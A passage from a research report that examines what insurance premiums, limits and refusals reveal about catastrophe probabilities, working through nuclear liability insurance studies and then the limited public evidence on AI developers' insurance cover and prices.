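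Companies may also just buy what similar companies buy. Solomon and colleagues report that most large companies bought between $25m and $50m of cover at the time. The State of California had $50m for dams and aircraft, San Francisco had $50m for dams, and the University of California had $50m for hospitals and stadiums. Three such different sets of risks are very unlikely to have the same worst case. The round number could instead reflect custom or the amount that insurers were willing to sell.

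Limits on supply can cap a tower for reasons unrelated to the buyer. According to Solomon and colleagues, state rules usually limited each policy to a small percentage of the insurer's assets. The sum of those limits across all willing insurers is the most cover anyone can buy for one risk, whether the chance of a loss is 1% or one in a million.

### When insurers refuse to quote

An insurer's refusal to sell cover above $500m at any price seems more informative about losses above that limit than a buyer's decision to stop there. Wood considers several interpretations of such a refusal by nuclear insurers. In the most alarming one, the refusal amounts to an infinite price, as if insurers thought a larger accident was certain.

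An insurer's refusal to sell a layer doesn't show that it thinks a loss there is likely if it has already sold the layer just below. An insurer that charges 2.68% on line for $200m excess of $300m can't expect to make money if it thinks the chance of a loss above $500m is higher than 2.68%. Any loss that reaches the next layer, $200m excess of $500m, also exhausts the one below, so a high perceived probability can't be why the same insurer refuses to sell the higher layer. It could still explain why a different insurer refuses, or why insurers refuse to cover the company at all.

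Wood also suggests that insurers may believe the worst accidents are very unlikely but be unable to spread the risk. With the invented curve, a layer of $200m excess of $500m has an expected loss of $1.35m a year. An insurer that charged only that much would need about 149 years of premiums to pay for one full loss, and the loss could happen in the first year.

When losses have a very heavy tail, spreading the risk can make an extreme loss more likely. If two independent risks each have a c/x^α chance of causing a loss above some very large amount x, an insurer that takes half of each, instead of all of one, loses more than x mainly when one of the losses exceeds 2x. The chance of that is about 2c/(2x)^α, which is 2^(1−α) times the original chance. Sharing therefore halves the chance of a loss that large when the tail index α is 2, but raises it by 23% when α is 0.7. *Distributionally Robust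 Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) also concludes that holding a single risk is safer than diversifying for any losses with an infinite mean.

A $200m limit removes this problem for a single layer, since its expected loss is always finite, and independent layers do diversify. The problem returns when one cause can trigger many layers at once. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, models insurers that have limited liability and face heavy-tailed risks. These insurers may offer no catastrophe cover, even though the market has enough capital to share the risk fully. Cover is missing in the model because insurers fail to coordinate, which could happen even if everyone agrees that the catastrophe is very unlikely.

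Insurers may also cap limits because they don't know how likely larger losses are. *Terrorism Losses and All* describes how some firms couldn't buy terrorism cover at any price after September 2001. Insurers had presumably raised their estimates of the probability, but they had also discovered that they didn't have a reliable estimate, and a refusal to sell doesn't show which of these was the reason. Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to avoid winning business only because they have underestimated the risk. If that charge exceeds what any buyer would pay, outsiders see no layer instead of an expensive one. Trout also expects that, without a legal cap on liability, the size and uncertainty of catastrophic AI risks would make premiums prohibitive.

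But high layers can be missing even when insurers understand the risk. Hurricanes and earthquakes have detailed models, yet *The market for catastrophe risk* finds that most insurers buy relatively little reinsurance against the largest events, where theory suggests protection is most valuable. The paper considers eight possible explanations and finds restrictions on supply the most convincing. A missing layer above an AI developer's tower therefore doesn't by itself show that insurers are frightened of AI in particular.

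A layer can even be missing because its risk is too small to justify insurers' minimum price. Wood reports that the manager of the nuclear insurance pools said no company would commit its resources for less than a minimum price. If that minimum were 1% of the layer's limit, the very remote layer from the previous section would cost 100 times its expected loss, and a buyer who agreed with the insurers about the risk would probably not buy it. The tower would then stop at $500m, just as it would if insurers had been too worried to quote.

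## What did nuclear insurance premiums reveal about reactor accidents?

The nuclear pools' minimum price was $1,000 a year for each $1m of cover, a rate on line of 0.1%. In 1973 an American insurance official used that price to estimate the chance of a serious reactor accident. Economists later combined nuclear premiums with expert opinion to estimate losses far above the insured amount.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited a US reactor owner's liability to the public for one accident to $560m. Private insurers covered the first $60m and the government the rest. The private part grew to $95m by 1973 and $160m by the early 1980s, and the American Nuclear Society puts it at $500m for a large reactor today. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* describes American Nuclear Insurers as the only pool that writes this coverage, so there are no competing quotes.

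### Denenberg's estimate

Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented his estimate at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant, more than five years before the accident there. Wood reports that Denenberg took the premiums for a typical reactor, assumed that 42% went on expenses, and divided the remaining 58% by the amount of cover in each band. This gave a loss on line for each band, which he read as the chance of an accident per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In the table below, the premium per $1m is an observed price, and the last two columns are calculated from it.

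| Off-site damage covered | Premium per $1m | Premium for the band | Inferred chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1m | $32,500 | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| $1m to $5m | $16,250 | $65,000 | 1 in 106 |
| $5m to $10m | $6,500 | $32,500 | 1 in 265 |
| $10m to $20m | $3,250 | $32,500 | 1 in 531 |
| $20m to $40m | $1,625 | $32,500 | 1 in 1,061 |
| $40m to $95m | $1,000 | $55,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

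Denenberg's best-known figure, about 1 in 1,700, comes from the last row, where $580 divided by $1m is 0.00058, or 0.058%. One passage in Wood's paper gives 0.0058, but his table has the right number. Strictly, the figure is an average across the band, like any loss on line.

Wood objects that the insurers had too little experience to set rates from claims and relied on judgement. Denenberg's calculation also assumes that they made no more than normal profits and charged nothing for bearing risk. Wood thinks the pools had ample opportunity to collude, though he notes that individual members could have offered extra cover and that there was no sign of anyone stopping them. He finds the assumption about risk harder to accept, because the price stays flat from $40m to $95m even though larger accidents should be less likely. Part of the price may therefore pay for bearing risk, in which case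 1 in 1,700 overstates the probability that insurers had in mind.

The pool manager said that no company would accept less than $1,000 per $1m. This makes the objection much stronger, because 1 in 1,700 is just that minimum price minus expenses.

The lower bands have a suspicious pattern too. Between $5m and $40m, the price per $1m halves each time the band doubles in width, so each of the three bands costs exactly $32,500, the same as the first $1m. Another halving would have given $812.50, which is below the minimum, and the price goes flat at that point instead. The midpoint method gives a tail index of exactly 1 for these three bands. The underwriters may have believed that the chance of an accident halves when its size doubles, but it seems at least as likely that they used a rule of thumb. The full $95m of cover costs exactly $250,000.

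In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) reject Denenberg's use of the last band for a different reason. Reactor owners had to buy all the private cover available, so only the $250,000 total affected the insurers' income, and they had no particular reason to care how it was divided between bands.

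The pool also refunded part of the premium after ten years if the industry's losses had been low. According to Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), the 1983 refund was 37% of the premiums paid in 1973, the year of Denenberg's testimony. If insurers had expected to return that much, and the 42% for expenses didn't already include it, only 21% of the premium was left for losses. Ignoring interest, the flat price would then imply a chance of about 1 in 4,800. In 1976, three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the insurance brokers Deitchman and King wrote in *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* that growing confidence in nuclear safety had brought large refunds and significantly lower rates.

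### What Three Mile Island could test

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Wood puts the damage claims at $25m and American experience at the time at about 500 reactor-years. He compares the resulting rate, 1 in 500 per reactor-year, with two earlier estimates for an accident of that size. Denenberg's method, which uses the price of the $20m to $40m band, gives about 1 in 1,060. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, gives 1 in 33,000.

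The study's engineers had listed the events that could start an accident and multiplied probabilities along each chain of failures that might follow. Any chain they overlooked would make the total too low. Wood calculates that the chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years was only 1.5% if the government's figure of 1 in 33,000 was right, and 38% if the insurers' implied 1 in 1,060 was right. He concludes that the accident makes the government's figure implausible and that the premiums were off by only a factor of two. He gives at least as much credit to the Union of Concerned Scientists as to the insurers. The Union, an anti-nuclear group, had made rough corrections that raised the study's expected damage about 60-fold.

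All three of Wood's rates concern off-site damage, so he is comparing the same kind of event, but the size of the event is less certain. Chernick and colleagues report that by 1981 the pool had paid or settled about $28m and set aside another $50m. If it eventually paid all of that, the accident belongs in the flat band, where the inferred chance is 1 in 1,724 and the premiums were off by a factor of more than three. Adjusting for inflation has the opposite effect. American consumer prices rose by more than 60% between 1973 and 1979, so $25m of claims was about $15m in the 1973 dollars of Denenberg's premiums. That puts the accident in the $10m to $20m band, where the inferred chance is 1 in 531, almost exactly the observed rate. Both the close match and the poor one depend on how the accident is measured, so neither is more reliable than the other.

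One accident also leaves the true rate very uncertain. If accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for one accident in 500 reactor-years runs from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure is outside that range, but an insurer's estimate could have been ten times too high or too low without the accident revealing the error.

Three Mile Island is even weaker evidence about catastrophes. The *Reactor Safety Study* estimates that accidents causing $25m of damage are 30 times as common as those causing $1bn. Wood suggests counting Three Mile Island as a thirtieth of a $1bn accident. A pessimist who had already assumed one catastrophe in 500 reactor-years would raise that estimate by only 3.3%.

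Later experience gives a rough check on the flat price. In *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap*, a pro-nuclear newsletter post, Devanney counts about 22,500 reactor-years worldwide, with one release the size of Chernobyl's and a much smaller one at Fukushima. At a rate of 1 in 1,724 reactor-years, there would have been about 13 accidents with damage near or above the top of the insured range. Reactor designs, liability laws and the value of money vary too much across that record for a precise comparison. But far fewer than 13 large accidents occurred, as one would expect if $1,000 per $1m was a minimum price rather than an estimate of risk.

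### A different method, and a higher rate

Chernick and colleagues use the whole premium instead of the price of one band. In 1981 the average reactor paid $380,000 a year for $160m of liability cover. They subtract 30% for expenses and assume that 99% of losses come from "major events" costing between $25m and $160m. If every size in that range is equally likely, the average major event costs $92.5m. If the likelihood of a loss is inversely proportional to its size, the average is about $73m. Dividing the expected annual losses from major events by these averages gives a chance of a major event of 1 in 353 or 1 in 277 per reactor-year.

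These rates are higher than Denenberg's partly because Chernick and colleagues assign 99% of the premium to large accidents, while Denenberg's schedule implies frequent small ones that use up much of it. Applied to his 1973 premiums, with an average major loss of $60m, their method would give about 1 in 420 instead of 1 in 1,060. They chose 99% because Three Mile Island accounted for nearly everything the pool had paid or reserved for reactor accidents. All the others together had cost less than $350,000. Their rates therefore depend on Three Mile Island through both the 99% assumption and premiums set after the accident, so their closeness to the observed rate of one in 517 reactor-years isn't independent confirmation.

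The rates also include any charge for risk and any allowance for refunds or investment income, so they are not pure probabilities. Premiums range from $273,000 to $750,000, depending on a reactor's size and surroundings. The highest premium probably belongs to a reactor near a city, where any large accident could cost the full $160m. On that basis the rate is 1 in 308, rather than the 1 in 140 obtained by dividing the premium by the lower average loss. The reactor costs more to insure mainly because an accident there would do more damage.

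Chernick and colleagues apply similar calculations to other nuclear policies. They get 1 in 187 for policies that cover the cost of replacing a closed reactor's electricity, and between 1 in 327 and 1 in 571 for insurance of the plant itself. Three Mile Island was a maximum loss for both kinds of policy, but only a moderate one for liability insurance. Combining these rates into one estimate for "a nuclear accident" would therefore average the chances of different events.

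In their 1987 paper, Dubin and Rothwell use an average premium of $800,000, administrative costs of 60% and a typical loss of $35m to derive a chance of about 0.9% per reactor-year of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a legal category that requires substantial off-site damage. This is at least 30 times the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of 0.03%, but that estimate is for a core meltdown, which might release very little radioactive material. They offer high administrative costs as another possible explanation for the gap. At 0.9% a year, the 517 reactor-years to early 1981 would have produced four or five extraordinary nuclear occurrences.

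### Two equations for losses above the cap

To estimate the value of the legal limit on liability, economists needed to know the expected damage above it, which the premiums don't reflect. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) tried to infer this damage from the premium for the first $160m of cover and an official estimate of the worst case. They estimated that the limit was worth $60m a year to each reactor before 1982, and $22m a year after Congress raised it from $560m to about $7bn in 1988.

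In a comment published under the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) point out an error in this calculation. The policy pays the first $160m of damage from any larger accident, as any layer does, but Dubin and Rothwell had treated it as covering only accidents with total damage between $1m and $160m. Because the premium also has to cover part of the damage from catastrophes, it implies that they are less likely than Dubin and Rothwell calculated.

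Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), give the corrected equations. Let f(q) be the probability density of an accident causing q million dollars of off-site damage in a reactor-year. Then

∫ q f(q) dq from 1 to 160, plus 160 × ∫ f(q) dq from 160 upwards, = 0.28

∫ f(q) dq from 10,000 upwards = 0.0000008.

The first equation sets the insurer's expected payment at $280,000 a year, which is a premium of $400,000 less 30% for overheads and profit. Its left side, written in terms of the exceedance probability S(x), is S(1) plus the integral of S(x) from 1 to 160, which is similar to the formula for the expected loss of any layer. The second equation uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate that the chance of a $10bn accident was 0.8 in a million per reactor-year.

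To join the two, the researchers assume a log-logistic curve, S(q) = 1/(1 + e^a q^b), with two unknowns, a and b, where b is the tail index for large losses. With the corrected equations, Heyes and Liston-Heyes reduce the estimated subsidy to $13.3m before 1988 and $2.3m after. They give Dubin and Rothwell's figure for the later period as $21m, slightly below the $22m in the original abstract.

### Do the curves fit the equations?

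Two equations are enough to determine a and b, but Heyes and Liston-Heyes combine them into one condition. They divide the left side of each equation by the right, multiply the two ratios together, and choose a and b to bring the product close to one. This doesn't ensure that both ratios are close to one, although they write that it does. A curve could make the expected insurance payments 100 times too high and the chance of a catastrophe 100 times too low, and the product would still be one.

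In the doctoral dissertation *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) finds a more basic mistake in both American studies. Their logistic formula gives the density of a + b × ln(q), where q is the damage in dollars. Getting the density of q itself requires multiplying by b/q, which neither study did. Without that factor, the density falls one power of q too slowly, which greatly exaggerates the largest losses.

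Restoring the missing factor gives a = 2.61 and b = 1.24, which imply a subsidy of about $33,000 per reactor-year before 1988 and $3,000 after. Integrating Horst's curve between the liability limit and $10bn confirms both subsidy figures. Horst's pre-1988 estimate is about 1/400 of the $13.3m that Heyes and Liston-Heyes had published, and 1/1,800 of Dubin and Rothwell's $60m.

Another check doesn't require a log-logistic curve, only one that flattens as losses grow, as actuaries often assume. Given the $280,000 of expected insurance payments, damage between $560m and $10bn can then contribute at most about $7.9m a year, and damage above $7bn at most about $0.8m. Both published figures are too high to fit the premium on that assumption.

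The Canadian version of the study can be tested in the same way. Canada limited a reactor owner's liability to C$75m, and in 1995 cover for a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, cost C$125,000. Subtracting 30% leaves C$87,500 in expected payments. Experts disagreed about the size and the chance of a worst-case accident, so Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculate the uninsured expected damage for ten combinations of the two. The last column in the table, added for this report, gives the highest uninsured expected damage that is consistent with the premium if no accident is larger than the worst case.

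| Worst-case damage | Published estimate, if the chance is 1 in 1 million | Published estimate, if the chance is 1 in 100,000 | Most the premium allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C$1bn | C$0.47m | C$0.96m | C$1.08m |
| C$10bn | C$10.31m | C$11.42m | C$11.6m |
| C$20bn | C$21.99m | C$22.63m | C$23.2m |
| C$40bn | C$45.39m | C$48.66m | C$46.6m |
| C$100bn | C$114.83m | C$145.69m | C$116.6m |

The limit follows from the bounds for any layer. The chance of damage above C$75m can't exceed C$87,500 divided by C$75m, or 0.117%, and the chance of a larger loss can't be higher. Two of the ten estimates exceed this limit. The largest is also inconsistent with the published total damage for that case, C$145.68m, which is slightly less than the uninsured part alone. Total damage should exceed uninsured damage by about C$0.09m in every case, and it does in the other nine, to within about C$0.01m.

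Most of the other estimates are suspiciously close to the limit. For uninsured damage to average C$114.83m, the chance of exceeding a given loss would have to stay near 0.115% almost all the way to C$100bn and then drop to one in a million, which a log-logistic curve can't do. The expert probability also has surprisingly little effect, since making a C$10bn accident ten times as likely raises the estimate by only 11%.

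Solving both equations exactly, with the b/q factor included, lowers the most optimistic estimate from C$0.47m to about C$5,000 and the most pessimistic from C$145.69m to about C$2.2m. The corrected estimates still differ by a factor of about 400, depending on which experts supply the worst case, even though they are based on the same premium.

### Other curves through the same premium

Horst's corrected American curve fits both equations, but it implies a 6.8% chance per reactor each year of an accident causing more than $1m of off-site damage. At that rate, there would have been about 35 such accidents in 517 reactor-years, but the pool's claims record to 1981 had one.

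Horst then works out what the premium implies without using a curve. If the insurer paid the full $160m for every accident above $1m, expected payments of $280,000 a year would imply a 0.175% annual chance of such an accident. Real accidents often cost less than $160m, so the implied chance must be higher. The 0.175% minimum would have meant about one accident by 1981, which is what happened. But Horst, looking back on another 25 years of reactor operation, considers even this minimum implausibly high.

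He suspects that expected losses make up less of the premium than the earlier studies assumed. His first alternative calculation includes the refund, which he assumes is 70% of the premium after ten years without an accident. It also assumes 42% for overheads and profit and a 7% interest rate. The minimum chance of an accident then falls from 0.175% to 0.057%. This is almost the same as Denenberg's figure, but the agreement depends on the share taken for overheads and profit. If that share is 60%, the minimum is 0.011%, and if it is 20%, the minimum is 0.112%.

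Horst's second alternative separates how often accidents happen from how large they are. It fixes the annual chance of an accident at 0.057% and uses a log-logistic curve only for the damage. He also tries a worst case of $500bn, because the official $10bn left out deaths and injuries. He calls this choice arbitrary and keeps the probability at 0.8 in a million.

| Curve | Worst case | Chance of an accident above $1m | Subsidy before 1988 | Subsidy after 1988 |
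|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected original | $10bn | 6.8% | $0.033m | $0.003m |
| With refunds | $10bn | 2.5% | $0.028m | $0.003m |
| With refunds | $500bn | 0.77% | $1.16m | $0.96m |
| Separate accident frequency | $10bn | 0.057% | $0.24m | $0.003m |
| Separate accident frequency | $500bn | 0.057% | $5.11m | $3.24m |

All five curves start from the same $400,000 premium, and their estimates for the period before 1988 range from $28,000 to $5.1m. With a $10bn worst case, changing the curve barely affects the estimate after 1988, because the $7bn limit is already close to the largest possible loss. With a $500bn worst case, the estimate is hundreds of times higher. In the refund model with that worst case, the tail index is 0.70, so the expected loss would be infinite without the maximum Horst imposed.

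The premium is also uncertain. Horst uses an average of $400,000 for 1984, while Dubin and Rothwell give about $800,000 in 1987. Rates may have risen in between, or the two averages may cover different sets of reactors.

People were using these estimates well before Horst corrected them. In the 1990s an expert witness in a Canadian court cited Dubin and Rothwell's $22m, which he said was equivalent to about half the capital cost of a reactor. Heyes described that testimony in the magazine Regulation (2002), where he also wrote that the two academic estimates were the only ones offered to Congress when it was debating renewal of the Price-Anderson Act.

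In the same article he harshly criticized the method, including his own part in it. The method treats premiums as if someone inside the insurance company knew the true probabilities and had priced them correctly. "Of course, no such person exists," he wrote. He called the situation "symmetric ignorance", in which insurers know no more than the economists studying their prices. He guessed that the subsidy could be anything from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

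## What cover can AI developers buy, and which prices are public?

AI developers don't publish the premiums they pay, whereas the economists who studied nuclear insurance had a published premium to use. Most of what outsiders know about developers' cover concerns its limits, and some of that comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

### What Anthropic has told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a registration statement for a public share offering, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. This document, also called an S-1, describes a company's finances and risks to the American securities regulator before the company sells shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks.

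In text quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic says its existing insurance policies may not cover all the liability its models could create, whether through misuse by others, a model's own behaviour or use in high-risk settings. It says any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to provide matching cover after a catastrophic incident. Anthropic calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and warns that it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

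A company has good reason to describe its risks broadly in an S-1, because investors who lose money may sue over a risk it left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic also says only that insurers might not provide enough cover, not that they have refused. The quoted passages show that Anthropic expects a gap in its cover, but they give no limit, retention or premium, so they don't show the size of loss at which the gap starts.

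Anthropic mentions both capacity and expertise. A shortage of either could leave a layer unsold, so an unsold layer doesn't by itself show that insurers think a loss there is likely.

OpenAI has no public equivalent. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that the listing won't go ahead, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to publish its drafts unless it goes ahead with the listing.

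### What existing policies cover

Developers have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to brokers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Trout describes which harms each kind of policy might pay for:

- Technology errors and omissions cover could respond if a negligently built AI agent gives wrong information, puts a bug in a customer's code or makes a payment that breaks a contract, and it sometimes includes intellectual property claims.
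- General liability cover could respond if an agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property.
- Some cyber policies might respond if an agent creates a security weakness or makes a data breach worse, though Trout considers this unusual.

Brokers generally expect these policies, together with the insurance that businesses buy for their own losses, to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Insurers are starting to add AI exclusions, but Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk they cover is in policies that neither include nor exclude it explicitly. So even if a developer published its general liability premium, an outsider couldn't tell how much of it was for AI.

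The headline limit of such a policy can also be misleading. Trout points out that policies have per-claim limits far below their annual limits. In his example, a company with a $5m per-claim limit suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. Because the lawsuits all come from one event, the insurer pays at most $5m in total.

Specialist AI policies cover AI risks more explicitly, but the amounts are small. A spokesman for Munich Re, a German reinsurer, told the Wall Street Journal that it provides up to $50m of cover for errors by AI models. Trout lists other products from the insurer Chubb and from start-ups including Armilla, Testudo and his own employer, AIUC. He says these products cover only small and medium-sized product accidents.

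Some specialist policies would suit a developer badly. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. A developer may release several models within one policy year, and Anthropic concedes in its filing that developers can't fully control what a model does. A price that applies only to a named model is also of little use for judging the more capable model that might replace it a few months later.

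Developers have also taken on some of their customers' risk. Trout notes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Such a promise can save thousands of customers from claiming on their own insurance, but it leaves the developer with many similar losses from a common cause. The price of the developer's top layer of insurance would then partly reflect how many customers it had promised to protect.

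### How high the cover goes

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, arranged with Aon's help. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the report, attributes the claim to someone familiar with the company's policy. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that the figure is disputed and that OpenAI has confirmed only that it has insurance.

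Even if the figure is right, it is hard to interpret. "Up to $300m" might be the total limit of a single tower, like the invented one in this report. It might also be the sum of several policies for different kinds of harm, in which case the full amount would not be available for any single loss. An outsider would also need to know the retention and the per-claim limits before comparing this cover with a possible loss.

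*The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model. If 3,000 businesses each claimed $2m because of the same fault, insurers would owe $6bn, 12 times the larger of Kalinich's figures.

Kalinich's statement is about how large a loss insurers as a group could survive, so it doesn't mean that any developer has a $500m tower. It also doesn't include a probability or a price. The table below compares his figure with other limits and losses.

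| Amount | What it refers to | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | Highest limit on Munich Re's policy for AI model errors | Stated by the insurer |
| Over $110m | Damages sought from Google by one solar company over a false AI search summary | Claimed in a lawsuit |
| Up to $300m | OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks in 2025 | Reported and disputed |
| $400m to $500m | Loss at one company that insurers could absorb | Broker's opinion |
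| $1.5bn | Anthropic's settlement with authors | Agreed payment |
| About $20bn | Most cover that any company has across all its policies | Trout's estimate |
| $131.7bn | Anthropic's cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026 | Company filing |

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a class action over its alleged use of pirated books to train its models. That is five times OpenAI's reported cover and three times the largest loss Kalinich thought insurers could absorb from one company. Anthropic's lawyers had warned the court of "unprecedented and potentially business-threatening statutory damages". Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic will pay part of the settlement from its own funds, which leaves open how much insurers will pay, if anything.

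The settlement shows that a loss above $500m is a realistic possibility for a frontier developer, one that builds the most advanced models. As a rough illustration, suppose it is the only loss of that size among five developers over four years. One loss in 20 developer-years is a rate of 5% a year per developer, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13% to 28% if such losses are independent and occur at a constant rate. But the settlement resolved a copyright claim about how Anthropic obtained training data. If a developer's tower covered copyright, lawsuits like this one could raise the price of its top layer, and an outsider might mistake the high price for evidence that insurers expected a catastrophic accident.

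### Why cover in the billions is missing

George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and could afford it. He said that cover on that scale for these liabilities "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Testudo sells AI insurance. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance broker Marsh Risk, also says that there is too little capacity for the risks created by the AI boom, but that this is changing.

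The limited amount each insurer will commit helps explain the shortage. If every insurer put up Munich Re's maximum of $50m, a $300m tower would need six insurers and a $2bn tower would need 40. At $25m each, which is more than many professional liability insurers will commit, a $2bn tower would need 80. A broker might run out of insurers interested in AI liability well before reaching $2bn, even if all of them thought the top layer was very unlikely to pay out.

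Insurers do provide billions of dollars of cover for other risks. Trout estimates that the largest single property and liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several such policies, but he estimates that no company has more than $20bn of cover in total. Even $20bn is less than 2% of the roughly $1.1tn of surplus capital that he reports for American property and liability insurers. Insurers therefore have enough capital for a $2bn AI tower but have chosen to use it elsewhere.

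Trout also estimates that American property and liability insurers have sold $30tn to $45tn of cover, or 27 to 41 times their surplus. They collect about $0.9tn in premiums a year, and the estimate assumes an average rate on line of 2% to 3%. Insurers can sell this much only because most policies don't pay out at the same time, so the risk of many claims arriving together gives them a reason to ration AI cover.

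Anthropic's warning about the whole industry's capacity is plausible for the largest AI losses, because a $1tn loss would use up almost all of American insurers' surplus. For a loss of a few billion dollars, insurers' reluctance to take on the risk is a better explanation for limited cover than a shortage of capital. None of these statements shows whether insurers would refuse to cover such a loss at any price or only at prices developers would consider paying.

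### The public prices

None of these sources gives a price for a high excess layer in a frontier developer's insurance tower. Press reports give a limit for OpenAI but no premium, and the quoted parts of Anthropic's filing give neither. Trout's figures are the closest substitute, but they are estimates for whole policies. The table groups the public evidence by type, and its last column applies each rate to a $300m limit.

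| Kind of price | What it refers to | Share of limit | Annual premium for $300m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed with a regulator | High layer for a frontier developer | None found | – |
| Quoted by an insurer | High layer for a frontier developer | None found | – |
| Reported by the press | High layer for a frontier developer | None found | – |
| Estimated from conversations with insurers | Compulsory catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars | 6% to 10% | $18m to $30m |
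| Estimated by Trout | Catastrophe cover without a change in the law | Over 10% | Over $30m |
| Typical range given by Trout | Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $0.9m to $9m |
| Typical range given by Trout | Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $0.15m to $1.5m |

The figure of over 10% is for covering catastrophic AI risks in the current market. Trout expects insurers either to refuse this cover or to charge that much and add exclusions that would remove much of the cover's value. The 6% to 10% range is for compulsory cover, which he expects to be hard to find at limits much above $500m.

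That threshold is close to Kalinich's $400m to $500m, which suggests that people in the market have a similar limit in mind. The evidence isn't strong, because both men rely on what insurers currently say they can bear, and the insurers may be repeating the same round number to each other.

The gap between AI and cyber prices may also be smaller than it looks in the table. Trout notes that cyber premiums are occasionally ten times higher for very large and complex companies, which would put them at 0.5% to 5% of the limit. A frontier developer is probably closer to those companies than to a typical cyber insurance buyer, and 5% isn't far below the 6% at the bottom of his AI range.

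AIUC, where Trout works, could benefit if the law required developers to buy insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research. This interest doesn't clearly favour a high or a low figure, because a high price makes the risk look serious but also makes compulsory insurance look expensive. A bigger problem is that he doesn't say how many insurers he spoke to, and none of them had to honour the price they mentioned.

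Real quotes might also be too low for lower layers and too high for higher ones. Trout expects that, for compulsory cover with limits of around $100m, several insurers would compete to win customers and collect claims data, which could make the cover too cheap. For much higher limits, fewer insurers would compete and the charge for uncertainty would matter more. Prices would then fall too slowly with height, making the estimated tail too heavy, as a flat loading does.

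The history of cyber insurance suggests that early prices can understate the probability of losses. Semafor reports that insurers struggled to price cyber risks in the 2010s because they had little past data, and that some suffered massive losses. Insurers then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and made more use of risk models.

### Converting 6% to 10% into expected loss

The loss ratio is an insurer's claims divided by its premiums. Trout says insurers typically aim for a loss ratio of 40% to 60%, depending on the business they write and the state of the market. If that range applied to his catastrophe cover, the loss on line would be between 2.4% (40% of 6%) and 6% (60% of 10%).

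This range of 2.4% to 6% is far above the 0.7% to 2.0% that came from dividing the same premiums by the multiples on Beazley's cyber bonds. The whole difference comes from the assumed loading. The target loss ratios are averages over many policies, most of which insure fairly ordinary losses. Expected claims usually make up a smaller share of the premium for a remote risk, so the higher range is more likely to be too high than too low.

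Neither range is the annual probability of an AI catastrophe. Trout's price is for a whole policy, which starts to pay once a loss exceeds the retention. Even if the policy covers only specified causes, such as an infrastructure failure, it would pay for a $60m incident as well as a $60bn one. If a $300m policy costs 8% of its limit, or $24m a year, and has a loss ratio of 50%, the insurer expects to pay $12m a year. It might expect one loss of $300m or more every 25 years, or one $60m loss every five years and nothing larger. The premium is the same in both cases, but only the first includes any chance of a catastrophe.

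The top layer of a tower could cost much less per dollar of cover than the tower as a whole. The Californian public district's four layers cost $1,178,265 for $25m of cover, an average of 4.7% of the limit, but the top layer costs only 2.0% of its limit. If the ratio were the same in a developer's tower, an average price of 6% to 10% would mean about 2.5% to 4.1% for the top layer. There is no reason to expect the same ratio, so this calculation only illustrates how far the top layer's price can be from the average.

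The price would also include a charge for ambiguity, as in the experiments described earlier, but its size for AI is unknown. If half of an 8% price were an ambiguity charge and a quarter covered expenses and capital, the loss on line would be 2%. Another insurer could reach the same 8% with a loss on line of 5% and a much smaller ambiguity charge, and conversations about price wouldn't reveal the difference.

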